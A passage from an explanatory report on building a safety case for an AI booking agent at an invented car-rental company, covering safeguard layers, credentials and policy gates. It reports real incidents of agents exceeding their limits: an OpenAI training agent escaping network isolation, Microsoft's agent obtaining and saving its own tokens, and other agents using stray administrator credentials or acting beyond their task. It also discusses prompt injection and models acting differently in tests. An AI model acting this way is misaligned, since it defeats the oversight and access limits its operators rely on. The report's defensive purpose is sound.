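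The conditions matter for a similar reason. If business doubled and the agent made 16 production writes a day, the same rate per write would produce two losses in ten years. Lee and colleagues distinguish a constrained claim, which holds only within stated limits, from an envelope-constrained claim, which also requires the system to detect when it has left those limits and move to a safe state, for instance by halting. An agent that works overnight needs an envelope-constrained claim, because otherwise, if the snapshots failed at midnight, it would keep changing bookings until someone came in.

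The invented company's top claim then becomes: "The agent causes on average at most one unrecoverable loss of booking data in ten years, provided that it uses the recorded model, harness, tools and credentials, it makes an average of no more than 8 production writes a day, and there is a snapshot no more than an hour old. If any of these conditions fails, the agent stops writing." Showing that the agent meets such a low rate requires a separate calculation and far more writes than a short trial provides.

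### Dividing the claim by hazard

The top claim is too broad to rest directly on test results, so the author must break it into smaller claims. The most obvious way is to argue about each hazard on the list separately. The author can also give each cause a share of the tolerated losses. If the invented company divides them equally among the agent's mistakes, prompt injection, uninstructed actions and stolen credentials, each may cause at most one loss in 40 years. For stolen credentials, the company should state this limit in years rather than per write, because a thief's actions don't depend on how many writes the agent makes.

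This division makes it easy to see when a hazard has no safeguard. Its weakness is that several hazards may depend on the same safeguard. If the arguments about all four causes end with the same report of a successful restore, the diagram shows four supported claims, even though one fault in the snapshots would undermine them all. The division also omits any hazard that nobody thought of, and adding detail to the listed hazards doesn't fix that.

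### Dividing it by layer

The author can instead divide the claim by whether safeguards prevent a bad write, detect it, stop the agent, or restore the data. Lee and colleagues describe two arguments of this kind. In a layered argument, each layer meets its own standard, and together the layers make the system safe. In a barrier argument, if one safeguard fails, another independent one catches the problem.

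AI companies often describe their own protections in layers. In August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI named three kinds of safeguard: monitoring, alignment and security. By November it was describing four layers, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains as follows:

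- Alignment: OpenAI trains the model to behave as its developers intend.
- Security and sandboxing: OpenAI limits the files, tools and networks that the model can reach.
- Blocking safeguards: software judges users' requests and the model's actions, and stops the dangerous ones.
- Monitoring and response: OpenAI looks for abnormal behaviour, investigates it and intervenes if necessary.

OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages of a model's life. 日本時事新聞 summarises the differences in a table, which in English runs roughly:

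| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train, test and use it in isolated environments | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for practical work, outside the isolated environments | Alignment, classifiers that block dangerous uses, and monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations use it widely | Alignment, classifiers, and investigation after the fact |

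During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model's alignment enough to rely on it, so it trains frontier models without live internet access. Research can also involve unusually large setups, such as the 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Employees need a model that can access the company's systems, so strict isolation would make it useless to them. After release, some users will deliberately try to cause harm, so OpenAI also searches for misuse after the fact, when it can combine evidence from several accounts.

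Feakins and colleagues object to separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. For example, a monitor can catch a model more easily if the model writes out its intention to cheat, and OpenAI already measures this property during training.

To the model's supplier, the booking agent is an external deployment. But the agent works inside the car-rental company's own systems, so for the company it is more like OpenAI's internal deployment. OpenAI gives models broad access because its employees do many kinds of work. The booking agent has one job, so the company need not copy OpenAI's shift towards alignment. It can keep the agent's access narrow and depend less on the model's good behaviour.

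Neither OpenAI's four layers nor the five in Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* include restoring damaged data. Google's five are isolated machines, defences against prompt injection, checks on code, review of proposed actions, and handover to the user. Leaving it out may be reasonable for companies that worry most about leaks and attacks on outsiders, which no backup can reverse. But a good backup may be the best protection when the harm is deleted bookings.

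A division by layer can also hide how long each step takes. On 20 September an agent in training at OpenAI got past the network isolation through a misconfigured internet service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the breach within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. One layer had failed and the next had caught the problem, as designed. In the time it took to stop the job, the booking agent would make about 40 more writes at its average pace.

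Layers may also fail together. For example, an intruder who takes over a single administrator's account might both widen the agent's permissions and silence the alerts. If prevention fails once in 100 attempts and detection misses one bad write in 100, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts only if the failures are independent. A shared weakness such as that account could make the real rate far higher. A barrier argument therefore needs evidence that the safeguards are independent, as well as evidence that each one works.

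### Dividing it by source of confidence

Another approach is to ask why the owner should believe that a particular harm, such as the deletion of the booking table, will not happen. It may be that nothing within the agent's reach gives it permission to delete the table, that an approval gate would prevent the deletion, or that nothing would stop the agent and the owner relies on the model not to try. The evidence for the first would be a list of permissions and some failed attempts at deletion. The second needs tests of the gate, and the third needs a record of the model's behaviour.

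Lee and colleagues treat all of these as capability-limited claims and sort them into control-based and intrinsic ones. Credential limits and refusals by a filter around the model are control-based. A refusal is intrinsic only if it comes from the model itself. The distinction is useful because a company that mistakes a filter's refusals for the model's own could lose them when it changes the harness. However, missing permissions and approval gates both count as control-based, although they fail in different ways. A missing permission prevents deletions for as long as the agent lacks it, but an approval gate has to work every time the agent attempts one.

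"The agent cannot" is the strongest of these claims if it is true, but it is easy to believe by mistake. PocketOS's staff could have made it in good faith about their token. Clinton suggests removing the delete operation from an agent's tools, but warns that an agent with a browser or a command line might delete something another way. The claim also doesn't rule out harm through permitted actions, since an agent that cannot delete a booking can still give it the wrong return date.

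Relying on the model is weaker because nobody can test it in every situation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests as proxies and warns that a model may recognise one and change its behaviour. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming" (roughly, second-guessing what a test is for) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, though one might expect the reverse. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production. Such tests can help the booking company choose between models, but they can't establish a rate as precise as 3.4 losses in 100,000 writes.

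### The booking agent's argument

The three divisions work best in combination. The invented company's argument starts with the ways in which bookings could be lost, places safeguards under each, and marks the source of confidence wherever a claim concerns what the agent might do. The evidence is what the company would need to collect:

- Top claim: on average, the agent causes at most one unrecoverable loss of booking data in ten years, or about 3.4 in 100,000 production writes. Owner: managing director.
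  - Context: the recorded model, harness, tools and credentials; an average of 8 production writes a day; hourly snapshots. The agent stops writing if any of these conditions fails.
  - Assumption A: the agent's other 392 daily writes cannot affect the bookings or their copies. Owner: platform engineer.
  - Assumption B: deletion, mass changes and small wrong changes are the only ways in which the agent could lose bookings. Owner: security lead.
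  - Claim 1: nobody using the agent's credentials can delete the booking database, its tables or its snapshots (cannot). Owner: database administrator.
    - Evidence: a list of the credentials' permissions, and failed attempts to delete a test copy with the same permissions.
    - Defeater: the agent may find a stronger credential, as at PocketOS. Answer: the administrator searches everything the agent can read and removes any such credential.
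  - Claim 2: no write changes more than one customer's bookings without a person's approval (prevented). Owner: harness engineer.
    - Evidence: trials in which the agent attempts larger changes.
    - Defeater: a thief who uses the credential directly bypasses the harness. Answer: the database enforces the same limit.
    - Defeater: many small writes could add up to a mass change. Answer: the database also limits the total per day.
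  - Claim 3: small wrong changes lead to an unrecoverable loss no more often than the top claim allows. Owner: bookings manager.
    - Claim 3.1: the model seldom makes a wrong change, even when a customer's message contains planted instructions (relied on). Owner: bookings manager.
      - Evidence: trials with ordinary and hostile messages.
      - Defeater: the model may behave differently in tests. Answer: none that is complete, so the company also checks a sample of real writes.
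    - Claim 3.2: staff notice wrong changes and stop the agent while they can still recover the right details. Owner: on-call lead.
      - Evidence: unannounced drills with wrong return dates.
      - Defeater: a plausible wrong date may go unnoticed for weeks. Answer: staff compare changed bookings with customers' requests every day, but the comparison will miss some errors.
    - Claim 3.3: staff can restore older bookings from snapshots and rebuild newer ones from payment records and emails. Owner: infrastructure engineer.
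      - Evidence: the latest full restore, with a count of the bookings recovered.
      - Defeater: one administrator's account may control both the database and every snapshot. Answer: the company keeps a copy under a separate account.
  - Accepted residual risk: a few wrong changes may escape both the daily comparison and repair, within the rate in the top claim. Owner: managing director.

The company can use the tree to work out how good the lower safeguards have to be. Suppose the model gets one production write in 500 wrong. Over ten years that comes to about 58 wrong writes, of which only one can be allowed to go uncorrected. Even if deletions and mass changes never cause a loss, staff must therefore notice and correct about 98% of the wrong writes. A perfect restore test would show only that staff can correct the errors they notice, so the company also needs the drills under claim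 3.2 to find out whether they notice enough of them.

Assumption B is the weakest part of the argument. For example, the agent might send a customer a false cancellation notice, and she might then cancel the real booking herself, which no database permission would prevent. The security lead owns the assumption and should look for more cases like this, preferably with help from someone who did not design the agent.

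Each owner keeps the evidence for a claim up to date and reports any new reason to doubt it. Studies of AI safety cases often neglect this work. At most a tenth of those that Lee and colleagues reviewed connected claims to monitoring and governance after deployment. The company should give each claim to the person most likely to hear about a relevant change. The database administrator, for instance, will normally know when someone changes a permission. If a claim depends on a supplier, such as a cloud provider, its owner should still be an employee, because the supplier has no duty to keep the company's safety case accurate.

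Accepting the remaining risk is separate from owning a technical claim. Clinton describes it as a deliberate act by people with the authority to do so. The database administrator can estimate how likely a loss is, but should not have to decide whether the business and its customers can bear it. In the invented company, the managing director makes that decision and signs a statement of the risk and the date the acceptance expires. The acceptance covers the wrong changes listed in the tree, but not a forgotten token that can delete the snapshots. If the administrator finds such a token, the agent should stop writing until someone has revoked it.

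## Issuing, limiting and revoking the agent's credentials

One forgotten token can undo every other limit on an agent, so the booking agent's safety case needs a claim about all its credentials together. The claim is that at every moment the agent can use only the authority its current task needs, which is the rule of least privilege. This must cover authority the company didn't give the agent, since the agent may find a password in a file or get another agent to act for it. Checking the claim also requires a written record, for each kind of task, of which records the agent has to change and how.

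Two parts of the invented company's argument depend on this claim. The first, that nobody using the agent's credentials can delete the booking database, fails if the agent obtains a stronger credential. The second, that the agent's 392 other daily writes cannot affect the bookings, is safe to assume only if those writes use credentials that the booking database rejects.

### A separate identity for each copy of the agent

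The company first has to give each running copy of the agent its own identity. If three copies share one account, the database can record that the account changed a booking but not which copy did it, and staff can't stop one copy without stopping all three. SC Media's *Why AI Agents Need an Identity Model, Not Just an API Key* describes a similar problem with an agent that processes expense reports. When every action uses the same permanent key, the logs show that the agent called the expenses system but not whose report prompted the call.

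The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety with more than 100 contributors, includes traceable identity among its ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, every agent has a unique identifier that other systems can verify, and its credentials list what they permit, expire after a set time and cannot be transferred. Other systems can then check which agent they are dealing with, investigators can attribute an action afterwards, and staff can stop the right agent. The report also recommends that companies verify an agent again when its underlying model changes. Such a check might have led Anthropic to reassess its incident-response agent, which behaved differently after a model upgrade although its permissions stayed the same.

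The agent also has to prove its identity, and a stored password would be one more secret to steal. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard that avoids this by giving running programs cryptographic identities. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, suggest it as one way to identify agents. At the invented company it might work like this:

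1. An engineer registers a description of the booking agent, such as the software package it runs from and the servers it may run on.
2. When a copy of the agent starts, it asks an identity service on the same server for a certificate.
3. The service asks the operating system which program is making the request, and compares the answer with the description.
4. If they match, the service issues a signed certificate that lasts perhaps an hour.
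5. The agent presents the certificate whenever it needs a credential for a task.

A thief can no longer steal a password and use it to obtain new credentials, but the company must now protect the key that signs the certificates. Companies usually give every copy of a program the same SPIFFE name, so the booking company would have to add a number for each copy. The certificate also identifies only the software, so it remains valid even when the agent is following instructions in a planted message.

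### Who asked for the work

To show who asked the agent to act, many systems use OAuth, a standard in which an authorisation server issues tokens that other services accept as proof of permission. Suppose a clerk asks the booking agent to move a customer's return date. The authorisation server checks the clerk's login, the agent's certificate and the company's rules, then signs a token with contents such as these:

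- Principal: the clerk
- Agent: booking agent, copy 3
- Accepted by: the booking service only
- Permits: changing the return date of one numbered booking
- Expires: 15 minutes after issue

The booking service checks the signature and each of these fields before it makes the change.

This is delegated access, because the token identifies both the clerk and the agent. With impersonated access, the agent uses the clerk's own login, and the booking service can't tell the two apart. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on common mistakes with agents' credentials, people now often give agents their own credentials. An agent that runs on an employee's laptop under the employee's account automatically impersonates the employee, usually with all the account's permissions.

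A delegated token should permit only what both the clerk and the agent may do. If a trainee clerk may not cancel bookings but the agent may, the trainee must not be able to cancel one by asking the agent. Security engineers call an agent that allows this a confused deputy.

No clerk requests the agent's overnight work, so the company could make itself the principal and have the token refer to a standing instruction that a particular employee owns. Bengio and colleagues add that some agents outlast the session in which a user authorised them, so companies need a rule on whether the credentials then expire, transfer to someone else or require new authorisation.

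Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not whether someone validly granted that authority or who is legally responsible for the result. The company can at least record which employees may delegate which tasks.

### Keeping the issuing service out of reach

An agent must not be able to issue itself credentials. Microsoft learned this from an early test of Azure SRE Agent, its agent for investigating and repairing faults in cloud systems. The agent was preparing a code change when its short-lived GitHub token expired. The harness was supposed to supply a new one, but the agent studied the harness's source code, started its own login and asked a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens for reuse, including one that could be used to obtain more.

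No attacker was involved. The token expired on time, but this gave little protection because the agent could read the code that obtained credentials, and a person was willing to approve the login.

Microsoft then moved the harness out of the agent's reach. The harness and the agent's reasoning now run in one environment, while the tools and any code the model writes run in a small virtual machine that shares no files with that environment. The virtual machine can reach only approved destinations, and Microsoft keeps the platform's real credentials out of it. A tool that needs a credential receives a placeholder. When the tool sends its request, a proxy outside the virtual machine checks the request and replaces the placeholder with a real, short-lived credential. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation.

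Microsoft writes that this closes the route its agent took. That seems right for the tokens, but an agent could still ask someone to type a password into a chat. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets agents ask users for more information, and NIST warns that agents can request credentials this way. The protocol's documentation warns against using this feature for sensitive information.

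Microsoft's account of the failures is credible because they reflect badly on its product. But Microsoft gives no figures on how well the redesign has worked, and it mentions later gaps. For example, the system blocked an action through one tool, but the agent could still perform it through another route.

### Giving the agent a secret, or using a broker

Microsoft's proxy is a credential broker, a service that holds a credential so that the agent doesn't have to. A broker can add the credential to the agent's request, as Microsoft's does, or make the call itself and return only the result.

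| Situation | The agent holds the secret | A broker holds the secret and makes the call |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text steers the agent | The agent may reveal the secret, and the stranger can then use it directly | The agent may make harmful requests within its permissions, but it has no secret to reveal |
| The agent copies what it sees into a log | The secret may end up in the log | The log contains only the request and the result |
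| The company wants a limit that the database does not offer | The harness enforces it, and a thief with the secret bypasses it | The broker enforces it on every call |
| An intruder breaks into the place that holds the secret | The intruder gains one agent's access | The intruder may gain the access of every agent that uses the broker |
| The agent asks for a permitted change with the wrong date | The database makes the change | The database makes the change |

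For the production database, the broker is the better choice as long as the company can protect it. But a broker that forwards any database command has to work out what each command will do, and the Opus 5 case showed that a command for comparing two database structures can erase a live database. A safer broker offers a short list of operations, such as changing the return date of one booking, and writes the database command itself. The broker's own credential should also lack permission to delete tables or snapshots.

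### Narrowing a credential and letting it expire

Ordinary OAuth permissions are often broad labels such as "write bookings", so an agent that needs to change one booking would be able to change them all. NIST mentions an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets a program request much more specific permissions. The company should limit each token to specific resources and operations, so that a token for managing domains, like the one at PocketOS, cannot delete a database.

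The company can also limit when the agent has each permission. The agent makes 8 production writes a day. If the authorisation server issues a 15-minute production credential only when the agent has such a write to make, the agent holds one for at most two hours a day, rather than the 24 hours it would if the server renewed the credential continuously.

An agent's permissions are harder to narrow when its tasks vary. Booth and colleagues ask how a company can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment. One approach is to start the agent with read access and make it request further permissions as it needs them. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" by reflex, so software should decide the routine ones.

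The token's 15-minute lifetime gives only limited protection, because an agent making one call a second could make 900 calls before the token expires. The agent normally makes about four writes in that time, so a fault that made it write every second could produce more than two days' worth of writes. Cutting the lifetime to one minute would still allow 60 calls, and the PocketOS agent did its damage with one.

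Expiry is more useful against later misuse than against a fast mistake, since a thief who steals the token at a random moment has on average seven and a half minutes to use it. To contain a fast mistake, the company needs to limit the number of writes. If the invented company's database refused more than 20 production writes a day, it would block a runaway agent after 20, however long the agent's token lasted.

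Access can also last longer than the token. If the authorisation server renews tokens automatically, an agent that has gone wrong gets another 15 minutes each time. Many databases check a credential only when a connection opens, so a connection made in the fourteenth minute may keep working for hours. The company should close these connections when the credential expires.

A thief may be able to use a copied token until it expires. Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. NIST recommends tying tokens to their rightful holder, for example with Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which also requires the agent to prove that it holds a private key. A copied token is useless without that key. But DPoP does not help against someone who controls the agent, because the agent will sign the harmful requests itself.

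### Revocation and stray secrets

The company should revoke a credential when the task ends, when that copy of the agent shuts down or when the employee who delegated the work leaves. Revocation may not take effect immediately, which matters most in an emergency. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will still accept a token the issuer has cancelled, so a revoked 15-minute token could keep working for almost 15 minutes. To avoid this, the service can check each token with the issuer, which adds a short delay to every call. Staff must also revoke anything the agent could use to obtain a replacement, such as the reusable token that Microsoft's agent saved.

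Revocation works only for credentials that someone knows about. According to NIST, people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, and an agent may use an orphaned credential (one that no longer has an owner) to gain more access. Agents also spread secrets. Microsoft's agent once found a customer's credential in a code repository, repeated it in its report and saved it to its memory with a reminder not to use it. This left copies in two places that nobody checked when replacing old secrets. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tools' output before the output reaches the model.

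The booking company should search everything the agent can read for stray secrets, including its memory, logs and chat channels. When staff find one, they should cancel it at the service that accepts it, because deleting the file leaves any copies of the secret working.

### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose the booking agent asks a second agent to write a confirmation email. The second agent needs the customer's name and the new return date, but not access to the booking database. If the first agent forwards its own token, the second can also change the booking.

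To prevent this, authority should never grow when one agent delegates to another. Let P be the set of actions the principal may take, A the set the first agent may take for its task, and B the set the second agent needs for its part. The second agent should receive at most P ∩ A ∩ B, the actions common to all three. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as a way to pass the details of the original authorisation from agent to agent so that authority narrows at each step.

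Microsoft applies a similar rule to the users of its agent, which whole teams share. The agent may never give the person who called it more authority than they already have. Controlling tokens is not enough to enforce this. For example, a user with few permissions could teach the agent a habit that it stores in shared memory, and the habit could then influence its work for an administrator. Microsoft therefore limits which memory each user can see or change.

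Agents can also delegate by sending each other ordinary messages. When Anthropic's incident-response agent used Slack to ask another agent for a code fix, it didn't pass on a token, because the second agent had its own access to the code. An agent that accepts such requests should therefore check whether the person behind them could have authorised the work.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that small misunderstandings can also spread quickly down a long chain of agents if each one complies without questioning its instructions. They recommend stricter limits for irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database. Narrow tokens limit the damage a misunderstanding can do, though they can't correct it.

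### NIST's unfinished guidance

The most prominent official effort to answer these questions is the NIST project that Booth and colleagues proposed in February 2026. Their concept paper asks, among other things:

- whether an agent's identity should be fixed or should change with each task;
- how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys;
- how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action;
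- whether permissions can change when the agent gains new tools;
- how to connect an agent's identity to the person who approves its actions;
- which controls can limit the damage after a prompt injection.

The paper proposes building on OAuth, SPIFFE and other existing standards. It covers agents inside organisations and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later. The project's first results may therefore not help much when a customer's own agent contacts the car-rental company to change a booking.

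The paper drew more than 600 responses. Responding to a separate NIST request for information about securing agents, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, warned that identity systems do not currently provide the detailed control people expect. In September NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. In October it published ten principles for agent identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, agents should have their own accountable identities and minimal, temporary, revocable access, and their permissions should be kept separate from their decisions about what to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

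The project was still inviting comments in mid-November, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, its page on the site of NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's new term for AI.) *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk listed for 10 November, described the demonstration as still planned. NIST intends to publish a practice guide with worked examples when the project ends. Until then, a company can use the concept paper's questions to find gaps in its own safety case, but it can't cite compliance with a finished NIST standard for agents.

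### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor who reviews the claim about credentials should ask for evidence from the running system:

- Identity: a list of every copy of the agent, and a sample of production writes that staff have traced to the copy, the task and the person who delegated it.
- Issue: proof that the agent cannot read or change the software that issues credentials, and the names of the people who can.
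- Scope: the effective permissions of every credential, measured on the live system.
- Expiry and revocation: a timed test of how long access really lasts after each, including through connections that are already open.
- Stray secrets: the results of the latest search, made with the agent's own read access, and proof that staff cancelled what they found.
- Delegation: trials in which a user or a second agent asks for something beyond its own authority.
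- Other routes: attempts to achieve a forbidden result with a different tool.

Effective permissions are what a credential can do once all its roles, group memberships and default settings combine. They may be much wider than the credential's name or the settings file suggests. Measuring them would have exposed the problem with the PocketOS token.

To measure the credential's actual permissions, the invented company can first get a full list of them from the database and the cloud provider. An engineer then obtains a credential the same way the agent does and tries both permitted and forbidden operations on the live system. The engineer uses only decoys, such as an invented booking, an empty table and a spare snapshot, because some of the forbidden operations may work. The company needs both steps because nobody can try every operation and the list may be wrong.

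A few attempts can be strong evidence here, unlike a few good answers from a language model, because a database applies its permissions the same way every time. If it blocks one attempt to delete the decoy table, it will block later attempts as long as the permissions stay the same. But an administrator can change a permission in seconds, so the company should repeat the measurement after every change to the agent's access, and also on a schedule to catch unreported changes.

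## Deciding which write actions may go ahead

Measuring a credential shows which kinds of write the agent can make, but not whether it should make a particular one. The booking agent needs permission to change return dates, and the same permission lets it change the date for the wrong customer. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that its work can continue. If the vendor and the amount are both within the agent's limits, the payment would go through, even though renewal commits the company to a contract, which was never part of the agent's task.

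The invented car-rental company therefore has to check each write as well as limit the credential. The check needs information that the credential doesn't contain, such as which customer asked for the change and how many bookings the agent has already changed that day.

### One write, from proposal to record

Suppose a customer emails the company to ask for two more days with her car. The write might go through these steps:

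1. Proposal: the model outputs a request to move the return date of one numbered booking from 3 June to 5 June. At this point the request is only text.
2. Interception: the harness sends the request to a policy service and waits.
3. Policy check: the service looks up whose booking it is, which address the email came from, whether the car is free and how many production writes the agent has made today.
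4. Decision: the service allows the write, rejects it or holds it for a person.
5. Execution: if the service allows the write, a broker obtains a credential and makes exactly that change.
6. Record: the service stores the proposal, the rule that decided it and the result.

The policy service should take its facts from the company's records. If the model could fill in a field such as "customer confirmed", the check would be no more reliable than the model. The broker must also carry out the exact request that the service approved, since an agent that could edit the request after approval could bypass the check.

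OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For the booking company, that means enforcing the most important limits in the broker and the database, because a thief or a second tool can bypass the harness.

### Why a prompt cannot control access

An instruction in a prompt is one more piece of text that the model takes into account. If the model goes against it, as PocketOS's agent did, nothing stops the tool call.

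*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with instruction files and, in some runs, a gate outside the model. With a neutral file and no gate, agents crossed the boundary in 4 of 60 runs. Elsewhere in the study, an agent running a DeepSeek model tried to purge a calendar using every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate blocked it seven times, and none of the requests reached the calendar service. The study's results were inconclusive on all of its formal questions by its own criteria, so its rates are weak evidence. The calendar example still illustrates well how a gate differs from an instruction file, because the gate blocked the agent even when it presented a stronger credential.

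Turning written rules into enforceable ones takes work. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in instruction files for Claude Code. An automated classifier estimated that the product's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and human reviewers' labels supported a lower figure. The permission rules cannot enforce "Never commit secrets", for example, because they do not inspect what a file contains. The booking company would have to rewrite its own rules in terms that a program can check, for instance by replacing "Be careful with production" with "no more than 20 production writes a day".

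Instructions are still worth writing because they reduce the number of bad proposals. In the safety case they belong under claims about the model's behaviour, which need separate evidence.

### Grading actions

The company can't give every write the same scrutiny, so it has to decide in advance how much each kind needs. Its engineers can ask whether staff could reverse the write, how many records it changes, whether it affects people outside the company, and whether any harm would start before anyone noticed. They should base the level of scrutiny on the most worrying answer.

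| Rule | Which writes it suits | Example at the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Staff can easily reverse the write, and it affects nobody outside the company | Adding an internal note to a booking |
| Allow with limits | Staff can reverse each write, but many together would do damage | Changing one booking's return date, within a limit of 20 production writes a day |
| Delay | The harm starts only when the write takes effect, and someone is likely to object before then | Removing a duplicate booking after 48 hours |
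| Require approval | The write affects several customers, or nobody can take it back | Changing the price of 50 bookings, or emailing a cancellation notice |
| Forbid | None of the agent's tasks needs the write, or it would disable a safeguard | Deleting a snapshot, or changing the agent's own permissions |

Whether a write should need approval depends more on what it can affect than on the name of the operation. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where agents may edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. Writes anywhere else in the user's home directory always need confirmation, because some files there control the agent's own permissions. Submitting a workflow also needs confirmation, even if the user has switched off prompts for routine commands.

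A write's grade can also depend on the system's current state. For example, restarting a router might usually be routine but become unacceptable while its backup is down. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair Microsoft's cloud network. The system sorts actions into read-only, low-risk, high-risk and destructive. Before each repair, it checks which customers a failure would affect, whether other equipment could take over, and whether repairs already under way would make things worse. It blocks any repair above a set threshold and passes it to a person.

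Microsoft's agents also gain or lose autonomy according to their record. An agent starts by making suggestions, then acts with prior approval, then with review afterwards, and may eventually handle approved categories of incident alone. Too many failures in one category automatically reduce its autonomy there. Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood incidents and that no action did more damage than the system had predicted. But Malik works for Microsoft and doesn't give the number of incidents, so the second result is hard to interpret.

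The proposals differ on how to handle actions that match no rule. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that applies its prohibitions first, then its list of permitted actions, and sends everything else to a person. Other designs reject whatever the rules don't cover. An agent that works overnight needs something closer to rejection, because there may be nobody to ask until morning.

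### Proving that a low-risk action is low-risk

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has worked on a similar problem in cyber defence. Its post *One does not simply defend agentically*, by Dave Chismon, argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers do. An attacker mostly faces technical problems, but a defender who blocks the wrong connection may shut down part of the business.

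According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC has outlined a framework for estimating the risk of defensive actions and finding the lowest-risk ones to automate. These are often tasks in which the agent advises a person and doesn't touch a system. The news site DIGIT reports that the NCSC also recommends first deciding how much autonomy an agent needs.

Chismon says researchers still need a way to prove deterministically that "low-risk" actions are low-risk. One of his examples is using AI to analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect. An agent could then close an unused route with proof that no client would be cut off, rather than someone's estimate that the risk is low.

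The problem is easier for the booking company because it can design the operation. An engineer can read the broker's code for changing a return date and confirm that it can't change two bookings at once. Showing that an internal note is harmless takes more work, since another program might read the note and act on it.

### Safer operations

Some actions can move to a less restrictive grade if the company changes how they work. With soft deletion, for example, the agent's delete function only marks a booking as deleted. A separate job removes the booking later, using a credential the agent can't obtain. The delay helps only if someone looks at the list of marked bookings before the job runs.

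A dry run shows what a command would do before it takes effect. The broker can run a database command inside a transaction (a group of changes that the database can still cancel), count the rows changed and then cancel the transaction. If the agent meant to correct one booking and the count is 3,000, the broker rejects the command. The data may change between the trial and the real run, so the broker should count again during the real run and make the change permanent only if the number still matches. Engineers must also confirm that the trial itself has no side effects, like the one that erased the live database in the Opus 5 case.

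Separate environments keep experiments away from customers' data. The company should give staging and production different accounts, and a staging credential should fail in production no matter how the agent labels its target. The agent can also prepare a change in one environment for someone else to release in another. In an example from OpenAI, a coding agent proposes a fix that it has no authority to merge.

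Rate limits catch repetition that a check on a single write would miss. The company's limit of 20 production writes a day is two and a half times the usual number. Above that limit, the broker should hold further requests for a person to review, because the extra writes may come from a runaway agent or from legitimate work, such as on a busy bank holiday.

### The Open Agent Passport

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, proposes a standard for checking each action before it happens, called the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a signed list of what an agent may do and within what limits, such as a maximum payment. A policy pack holds the rules for one type of action. Before every tool call, a program outside the model computes

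authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

where T is the tool call, P the passport, Π the policy pack, D the decision and L a signed log entry. The program works through these questions in order:

1. Is the passport active?
2. Does it include this type of action?
3. Is there a policy pack for this type of action?
4. Has the agent's owner passed the level of identity checks that the pack demands?
5. Do the details break any rule, such as a limit on the amount?
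6. Does the action need someone's approval?

The program denies an action if it fails any of the first five questions or if the policy service is unreachable. The rules may only compare numbers and check whether an item is on a list, so the program always reaches a decision, and the same inputs always produce the same one. Uchibeke calls this deterministic authorisation. No model takes part in the decision, so nobody can change it by persuasion.

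Uchibeke tested the design with a public game in which visitors tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded, despite a $5,000 prize.

The zero is weak evidence that the policy works well, because the strictest policy gave the agent no capabilities and a transfer limit of $0, so it would have blocked an honest transfer too. Elsewhere the paper describes the same policy as allowing transfers to listed recipients within set limits, which is hard to reconcile with those settings. The test shows that persuading the model wasn't enough to get past the program, but not how well a useful policy separates good requests from bad ones. The booking agent needs a useful policy because its job is to change bookings.

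Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The online service took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, not counting network time. For 400 writes a day, that adds up to about 21 seconds.

The design has other limits, most of which Uchibeke acknowledges:

- The harness has to call the program before each action, and anyone who controls the harness can skip it.
- The first version judges each call separately, so a series of small transfers can exceed a limit that one large transfer would break. A draft of the next version keeps running totals.
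- The standard allows the program to refer an action to a person, but the published software does not yet do so.
- A harmful action within the limits still goes through, such as a plausible but wrong return date.

Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software, and the test covers only banking. The paper also cites PCAS, a separate system with similar checks, which raised agents' compliance with policies from 48% to 93%. This result somewhat supports the general approach but doesn't validate the passport itself.

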